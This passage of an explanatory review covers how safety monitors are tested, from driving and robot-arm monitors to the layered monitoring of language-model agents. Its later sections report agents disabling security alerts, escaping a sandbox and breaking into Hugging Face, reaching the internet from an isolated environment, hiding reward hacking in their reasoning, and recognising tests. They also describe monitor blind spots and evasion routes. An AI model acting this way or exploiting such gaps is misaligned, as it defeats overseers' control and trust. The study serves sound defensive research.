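Further training didn't always make the monitored car less safe. The share of crashes prevented hardly changed from C1 to C2, and the monitored car crashed less with C2 at every traffic level. Even with C5, it crashed less than with C1.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. Each run could end in only one crash, so there were at most 600 crashes per traffic level. With so few, the 4% difference in default traffic could easily be chance, but the drop from 76% to 57% of crashes prevented is too large to be. The controllers also come from a single course of training, which can't show how common the effect is. Even C5 crashed every two to three kilometres without the monitor, and in this set-up the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. Terrosi and colleagues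 therefore offer the study as proof that the effect exists. They argue that a safety case can't assume it is rare, but they don't expect their numbers to apply to real cars.

### Later evidence from a robot arm

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, found a similar drop in the catch rate, but the number of uncaught failures fell in their main comparison. A simulated robot arm placed a cube in a tray, and the monitor, a vision-language model, judged from a picture whether the arm had succeeded. The team adjusted the arm's controller over several rounds, using only attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. For comparison, they adjusted another controller using all its attempts. The monitor stayed the same and did not influence either controller.

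The results below cover "hovering" failures, in which the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor.

| | No training | Trained on all attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in hovering | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovering failures missed | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Attempts with a missed hovering failure | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

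After the AI component was retrained on successful attempts, the monitor missed half of the hovering failures, up from under a third, but so few of these failures remained that it missed fewer in total. Retraining on all attempts barely changed the success rate, yet missed hovering failures rose by nearly half. So an unchanged success rate is not evidence that a monitor's old results still hold.

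The tray's rim explains much of the drop. When the arm holds the cube below the rim, the rim can hide the gap under the cube from the low camera. In a separate test, the monitor accepted 148 of 160 such cubes as correctly placed, but none of 160 cubes held above the rim. Training on successes raised the share of hovering failures in which the cube was below the rim from 31% to 53%.

Retraining can also change the catch rate for one type of failure. In the driving example, the 95% and 20% might not hold after retraining, because the remaining failures with a vehicle ahead could be the hardest to detect.

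The main result comes from one combination of monitor, task and camera, and the controller was a simple script with adjustable settings. Guan and colleagues designed the comparison after seeing earlier results, so its result still needs independent confirmation.

### Checker coverage and the independence assumption

Software engineers studied this problem before neural networks were common in vehicles. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analysed programs paired with a checker and defined the checker's coverage as the probability that it flags an output, given that the output is wrong.

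One of their examples is a program that calculates sin(x), with a checker that rejects results above 1 or clearly above x. For x = 1, where the correct answer is 0.84, the checker flags 1.2 but accepts 0.5. Its coverage is high if the program's errors are mostly far too large, and zero if they are all too small. A programmer who fixes a bug that made results far too large but introduces one that makes them too small makes the whole system worse, even if the program now fails less often. The checker's coverage is therefore defined only for a specific program.

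Evaluators may still be tempted to measure the component and the monitor separately and multiply the results. This assumes that the monitor works equally well wherever the component fails. Popov and Strigini's correction, in the terms used here, is

P(uncaught failure) = P(failure) × (1 − average catch rate) − covariance

The covariance is negative if the monitor tends to catch fewer failures on the inputs where the component fails more often. Suppose half of all frames are clear and half are foggy. The component fails on 1% of clear frames, where the monitor catches 95% of failures, and on 19% of foggy frames, where it catches 55%. The averages are a 10% failure rate and a 75% catch rate, so multiplying gives 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% uncaught failures. The true figure is

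0.5 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.45 ≈ 4.3%

The covariance of −1.8 percentage points accounts for the difference. The monitor catches only 57% of failures because 95% of them occur in fog. Evaluators can avoid this error by weighting each condition by its share of failures instead of its share of driving.

Popov and Strigini point out that the covariance can also be positive, for instance if a monitor is especially good at detecting failures in fog. Assuming independence would then understate safety. But if the monitor and the component read the same images, they will probably do poorly on the same ones, as Gottschalk and colleagues found with the networks they tested.

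Checks written by the same author can also share blind spots. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested AI coding agents that wrote programs to play a video game, some with built-in checks. Of 111 failures that the paper classes as "blind", the programs' own checks missed 59%, while a general monitor missed 3%.

### What to repeat and what to reuse

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the AI component requires a new assessment of the whole system. Much of the test material can still be reused, depending on what has changed.

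| Change | Repeat | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Component retrained | Failure labels, accuracy in each condition, whole-system tests | Scenarios, and annotations of what each image contains |
| Sensor replaced | The same, plus threshold calibration and disturbance tests | Scenario descriptions |
| Alarm threshold moved | Whole-system tests | Stored monitor scores, to recalculate misses and false alarms |
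| New region | Tests in new conditions, and estimates of how common each condition is | Results for conditions found in both regions, with new weights |
| Brakes, tyres or load changed | Time budget, physical limits used by the monitor, whole-system tests | Accuracy on recorded data |

The pedestrians' positions in the test images stay the same after retraining, but the detector misses pedestrians in different images, so the team has to run the new detector on every image to find its failures. If the monitor reads the detector's internal features, the team also has to rebuild the monitor, because its records describe the old network.

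A useful early check is to run the old and new components on the same cases and list the cases that only the new one fails. Popov and Strigini show that we can be certain a change to the component won't make the system worse only if the change adds no failures. In the driving example, at least ten of the 30 crossing failures are new, and testing the monitor on them would quickly expose the problem. Guan and colleagues also recommend keeping a set of cases close to the boundary between success and failure, such as cubes held just below the rim.

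These checks can't replace a new estimate of the miss rate, and that estimate requires more runs as the component improves because failures become rarer. Collecting 300 failures takes about 30,000 runs with the old controller and 79,000 with the new one.

A monitor may need changing even if the AI component stays the same. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested a safety shield, a monitor that replaces unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones. It calculates braking distance as

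mass × speed² / (2 × braking force)

Halving the braking force doubles the braking distance. When the team weakened a simulated vehicle's brakes or increased its mass without updating the shield, the vehicle hit obstacles. Entering the new values in the shield eliminated the collisions at every setting tested without retraining the controller, though the shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. The simulation had no noise and the team knew the new values exactly, whereas a real car's brakes wear gradually and someone has to measure their force.

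A staged release can catch problems that these tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) put each new version of a simulated robot's skills through compatibility checks, isolated tests and shadow mode before activating it. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the regressions, none of which had shown up in the isolated tests. The staged process activated no unsafe versions over six rounds of upgrades, but its task success rate was lower than with immediate upgrades (67.4% against 72.9%). Returning to the old version worked in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation, so a team should test the rollback too.

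### Checking the monitor with field data

After release, staff often review only the cases that triggered an alarm. As in shadow mode, this leaves the misses uncounted.

In the driving example, retraining cuts correct alarms from 80 to 13.6 per 10,000 runs and leaves 24.4 failures uncaught. Correct alarms would have fallen by the same amount if both types of failure had become rarer by the same proportion, but only 3.4 of the 17 remaining failures would then have gone uncaught. Reviewers can tell the two cases apart by the mix of correct alarms, because crossing traffic's share rises from 5% to 44% instead of staying at 5%. They should therefore record the type of each failure and the software version.

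To estimate the miss rate, the team needs labels for cases without an alarm. These can come from a random review or from a source that finds failures independently of the alarm. If a second sensor reveals 50 failures and the monitor raised an alarm on 40 of them, the monitor's catch rate is about 80%, but only for the kinds of failure that the second sensor can reveal.

An alarm can also hide the label, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed otherwise. The team can store the sensor data and the component's output, and later check whether the output was wrong. It can then replay the scene in a simulator without the braking, the reverse of the replay in the driving study, to see whether the error would have caused a crash.

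Other labels arrive late, such as those from crash reports or repair records. Suppose 60% of missed failures are discovered within a month. If 12 are known a month after a set of drives, the best estimate of the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. A team that compared the new version's 12 with the full count for an older version would think the new version safer than it is. The correction assumes that the new version's failures are discovered as quickly as the old version's were.

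Some checks need no failure labels. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that tests whether a machine's observed motion still satisfies a learned safety certificate, a function meant to show that the machine will stay within safe limits. An alarm means the certificate may no longer apply. This check doesn't give a miss rate, and the team may have to retrain the certificate along with the controller.

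Field data can also cause the drop in coverage that it is meant to detect, if developers use it for retraining. Of the 80 failures that the monitor caught before retraining, 76 involved a vehicle ahead. A developer who retrained the controller mainly on cases that raised an alarm would therefore teach it to avoid failures that the monitor already catches, and give it few examples of those it misses. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using alarms in training makes the drop in coverage worse.

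## How are monitors of language-model systems tested?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps, such as running a command or sending an email. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and disabled security alerts because it applied the instruction to them too. Few designers of test scenarios would have thought of this case, and an administrator might run the same command for a good reason.

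An agent's input can be anything that a person types or a web page contains, so testers can't cover it with a grid of values as they can with speed and rain. Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that are each permitted. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer records and to email outside suppliers. If it reads the records and then emails a supplier, it can leak them, and a monitor that judges each step separately would raise no alarm.

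Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that an agent can take a different path each time it starts from the same state, so a single pass is weak evidence. Of the 262 papers they sorted, 105 dealt mainly with agents' behaviour and only 14 with whether that behaviour stays acceptable over long tasks and after updates. The monitor is often a language model too, so its verdict on the same record can vary, and it may share the agent's blind spots.

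### Monitorability and what a monitor can read

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a property of the monitored system, but evaluators can only measure it with a particular monitor. If the same monitor misses 5% of agent A's violations and 20% of agent B's, B is probably harder to monitor. If the agent and the monitor both change between tests, evaluators can't tell which caused the difference in miss rates.

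Language-model monitors commonly read an agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), its reasoning (the text the model generates before it acts), or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Other monitors read the model's internal activations, or records from outside the agent, such as network logs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a security company's co-founder, recommends logs made by the systems the agent acts on, because agents have weakened their own monitors in the past.

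AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. For example, studies disagree on whether seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that saw the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI test with the opposite result. In that test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

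OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the rise. A gap of 32 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance even with 30 independent records, but OpenAI's records all came from one simulated setting. The reasoning may have provided an innocent explanation for actions the monitor would otherwise have flagged. People can be influenced in the same way. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis in which the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that engineers reviewing an agent's code tend to accept the explanation the agent sends with it.

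An evaluator can test whether the extra input helps a particular system's monitor by running the monitor on the same cases with and without that input, much as Advani and colleagues did for driving networks. The result may not hold for newer models. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening in these models, some faster than they had expected.

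### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a description of the system that monitors its own agents. As NDTV Profit reports, it has four layers:

| Layer | What does the checking | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small classifiers | The model's internal activity |
| 1 | A language-model reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent that can run code | Transcripts from the whole task, and the purpose of the evaluation |
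| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, system telemetry and records of past incidents |

This is a staged monitor, so a violation that Layer 0 clears normally gets no further review. OpenAI therefore tunes the probes to flag too much rather than too little, and sends a random 5% of what they clear for further review. OpenAI skips Layer 0 for training runs of its most advanced models and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In those cases, the language-model reviewer runs on every turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space.

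OpenAI tested the system by replaying the record of an incident earlier in 2026, in which its agents escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. These times are more informative than a report that the system detected the incident, because they show how long responders would have had to act. But the replay is a single test case, and OpenAI had strengthened the system after the incident, so the system may still miss failures its developers did not have in mind.

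A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case can be used to estimate a miss rate, because OpenAI already knew about both incidents.

Using a monitor in training could also change the failures it has to catch. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their training rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. If training penalised every attempt that triggered an alarm, the model might learn to avoid the alarm instead of the misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. Terrosi and colleagues left open whether using alarms in training worsens a monitor's coverage, and OpenAI's precaution suggests that the danger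 is real for language models.

### What a random 5% can reveal

The random review makes it possible to estimate how many violations Layer 0 misses. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions in a month. Layer 0 flags 40,000 and clears 960,000. Reviewers confirm 760 violations among the flagged sessions. They also review 5% of the cleared sessions, or 48,000, and find 12 violations there. Each reviewed session represents 20 cleared ones, so

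estimated misses = 12 / 0.05 = 240

estimated catch rate = 760 / (760 + 240) = 76%

Without the sample, the company would know about the 760 but could not estimate the rest. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 cases. The 95% interval for a count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21, which gives between 124 and 420 misses and a catch rate between 64% and 86%. If the reviewers had found no violations, the 3/n rule would still give an upper limit of about 60 among the cleared sessions. The sample can easily miss a rare type of violation. If it occurs in five cleared sessions, the chance that none of them is reviewed is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

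The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they miss the same share in flagged and cleared sessions, the errors cancel and the catch rate is still 76%. But violations that get past the probes may be harder for reviewers to spot. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the violations in flagged sessions and 40% of those in cleared ones. The true totals are then 760 / 0.8 = 950 and 240 / 0.4 = 600, and Layer 0's catch rate is 950 / 1,550, or about 61%.

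False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. A reviewer that wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 would raise about 48 false alarms in the sample, four times the number of real violations. Counting these as violations would increase the estimate from 240 misses to 1,200, so people have to confirm each finding.

To test the reviewer, the company can hide known violations among the sessions the reviewer checks. It can also have people read a random sample of what the reviewer clears. This sample matters most for the training runs and Codex sessions that skip Layer 0, because they never appear in a sample of what Layer 0 clears.

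### Checking a driving model against its own reasoning

Some driving models also state their reasoning, and a monitor can check whether the planned path matches it. *Drive the Thoughts*, from August 2026, tested this kind of check on Alpamayo 1.5, a newer version of the model that Priyadershi and Frtunikj had tested with noise and fog. The team collected 150 pairs, each with a short explanation and the path planned for the next 6.4 seconds.

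Annotators first judged the explanations without looking at the paths. They counted an explanation as reliable if it matched the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Only 100 of the 150 explanations were reliable. Most of the others described something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was in fact in the next lane. For lane changes, 16 of 42 explanations were reliable. In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable explanations, the path contradicted or departed from the explanation.

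The team then built three monitors to find such mismatches:

- The label monitor sorts the explanation and the path into a fixed list of manoeuvres and compares the results.
- The ego-frame monitor gives a language model, called the judge, the explanation and the path's raw coordinates as seen from the car.
- The lane-aware monitor also tells the judge how the path runs relative to the lane it follows best.

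The extra information helps because a car that follows a bend moves sideways in raw coordinates, as if it were changing lanes. The team scored the monitors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With four different language models as judges, the ego-frame monitor had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62 and the lane-aware monitor had scores of 0.65 to 0.82. A monitor that flagged all 100 pairs would score 0.41, with 26% precision and 100% recall, so the ego-frame monitor is only a modest improvement on constant alarms.

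Inconsistent paths were unsafe more often than consistent ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). Even a perfect consistency monitor would therefore miss two of the nine unsafe paths, and 19 of its 26 alarms would be for safe paths. It would also raise no alarm when the car faithfully follows a bad explanation. The team presents the check as one part of a safety monitor and acknowledges that false alarms are common.

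The labels are a weak point. Both annotators labelled 20 pairs while they refined the criteria, then one labelled the other 130 and the second independently repeated only 10. They agreed on the reliability of 9 of the 10 explanations, but the Wilson interval for that result runs from 60% to 98%, so the true level of agreement could be quite poor. With only 26 mismatches, a few wrong labels can change the scores. For example, a monitor that catches 21 of them with 4 false alarms has an F1 of 0.82, but its F1 would be 0.75 if three of those 21 were really consistent.

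The test was also offline, so the results can't show whether a warning would have prevented a crash. Because the team chose scenes for variety, the share of unreliable explanations could be quite different in ordinary driving.

### Rules about order and rules about content

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, October 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system that combines two monitors for agents that use tools. The agent in the study responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies a repair and sends a report to an outside party. A rule-based monitor requires approval and a recent checkpoint before the repair, much like the request-and-grant rule in Signal Temporal Logic. A content monitor checks the report's text and destination.

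Ferrando ran the agent with both monitors and then removed one at a time. The rule-based monitor alone can't stop a report from going to the wrong recipient, because it doesn't check the report's content or destination. The content monitor alone can't stop an unapproved repair, because it doesn't track the order of events. Both monitors are therefore needed for these requirements, but this largely follows from the design, since each monitor receives only the information for its own rule. The experiment doesn't estimate how often a real agent would break either rule.

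Ferrando measured the connecting framework's overhead separately from the monitors' own computation. To estimate the total overhead, a developer has to add the time the monitors take, which could be far longer if one of them is a language model.

The study's more useful lesson is that evaluators should repeat their tests after any change to what the monitor receives, even if its rule stays the same. For example, a rule may allow at most six events between approval and repair. If the agent gets approval, takes six diagnostic readings, saves a checkpoint and starts the repair, there are seven events in between, so the monitor should block the repair. If someone filters out the diagnostics to save computation, the monitor receives only the checkpoint in between and allows the repair.

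Evaluators must also count attempts and effects separately. If an agent tries an unapproved repair 50 times and the monitor blocks it every time, the log contains 50 violations but there is no harm. Some rule-based monitors stay in a violation state after the first attempt and block every later request, including approved ones. A test that ended with the first blocked attempt would not reveal this loss of availability.

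Ferrando proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect if four conditions hold. Every action must pass through a checkpoint, the system must handle actions one at a time, the monitor must reject every unsafe action, and a rejection or a monitor failure must stop the action. Testers can try to break each condition. For example, they can send two requests at once, or make the monitor time out and check whether the action still goes ahead.

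### Which tests carry over

Many of the methods for cars and robots also work, with small changes, for agents. Violations are rare, so precision again depends on the base rate, and too many false alarms overwhelm the people who review them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, compare these reviewers to cybersecurity teams, who face thousands of alerts a day. They also report that one set of real-time classifiers at the AI developer Anthropic could add more than 20% to the cost of running the model.

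Repeated runs of the same task, like neighbouring video frames, are not independent cases. Evaluators can hold out whole tasks, tools or agent models from the monitor's development, just as they would hold out a condition such as rain at night. Holding out a model is especially important because developers replace models often. Help Net Security reports that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

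Delay matters as much for agents as for cars, but the deadline is when an action takes effect. In June 2026, OpenAI's review of its coding agents arrived about 30 minutes after a session, when engineers might already have merged the code. If half of all harmful changes go live before the review arrives, a monitor that recognises 90% of all harmful changes can stop only about 45%.

Labels are harder to carry over. Whether a detector missed a pedestrian is clear, but people can disagree about whether an agent exceeded its instructions. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that researchers often rely on rules of thumb to decide, and that the resulting errors make the estimates less reliable. The effect can be large when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records contain a violation, and the labelling rule marks all 20 plus 2% of the harmless records, for a total of about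 40. A monitor that flagged exactly the 20 real violations would appear to miss about half.

Unlike pedestrian detectors, agents may also recognise that they are being tested. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models voiced this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real Codex sessions. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about what a test measures respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Violations collected in tests may therefore differ in frequency, and perhaps in kind, from those in real use.

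### The missing scenario set

The largest gap is that there is no agreed set of test scenarios. A company that deploys an agent can choose its own, whereas a manufacturer seeking EU approval for a fully automated vehicle must test it on every relevant scenario in a minimum set. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, note that business agents have no equivalent of the standards that require aircraft, medical devices and cars to be tested before deployment. Without a shared set of scenarios, published miss rates are hard to compare, because they depend strongly on how demanding the test cases are.

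Tuan and Sanyal tried to generate scenarios from regulations. They first define an "operational envelope", which plays the role of an ODD and specifies what an agent may do, in which fields, under which rules and with how much independence. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction but not approve a loan. Software then turns each rule into at least two scenarios, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should reject a violation. If the rule contains a number, such as the $10,000 above which transactions must be reported, the software adds cases just above and below it.

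In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios from finance, insurance and healthcare, this method had the best result, covering 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented users. But after correction for multiple comparisons, it was not significantly better than simply asking a language model for scenarios. The scenarios test the agent, so to test a monitor, each would need a run in which the agent breaks the rule and one in which it doesn't.

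*Monitoring Monitorability* offers a common set of tests for monitors that read a model's reasoning. Some tests change the agent's situation and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behaviour. Others check whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, or identify a property of the result, such as whether the agent completed a hidden harmful task. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls for standards to measure monitorability, so the industry does not yet treat any one set of tests as the standard.

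OpenAI finds some of its test cases with automated auditors, which change tasks and surroundings until a model misbehaves. The company turns confirmed cases into fixed tests and checks whether its safeguards would catch them. Such a collection can grow quickly, but the developer still decides what goes into it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced.

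An agreed set would also become outdated faster than those for cars. Testers can still use the crash types that NHTSA published in 2007, but OpenAI reports that newer models may easily recognise test environments as artificial even if those environments seemed realistic to the previous generation.
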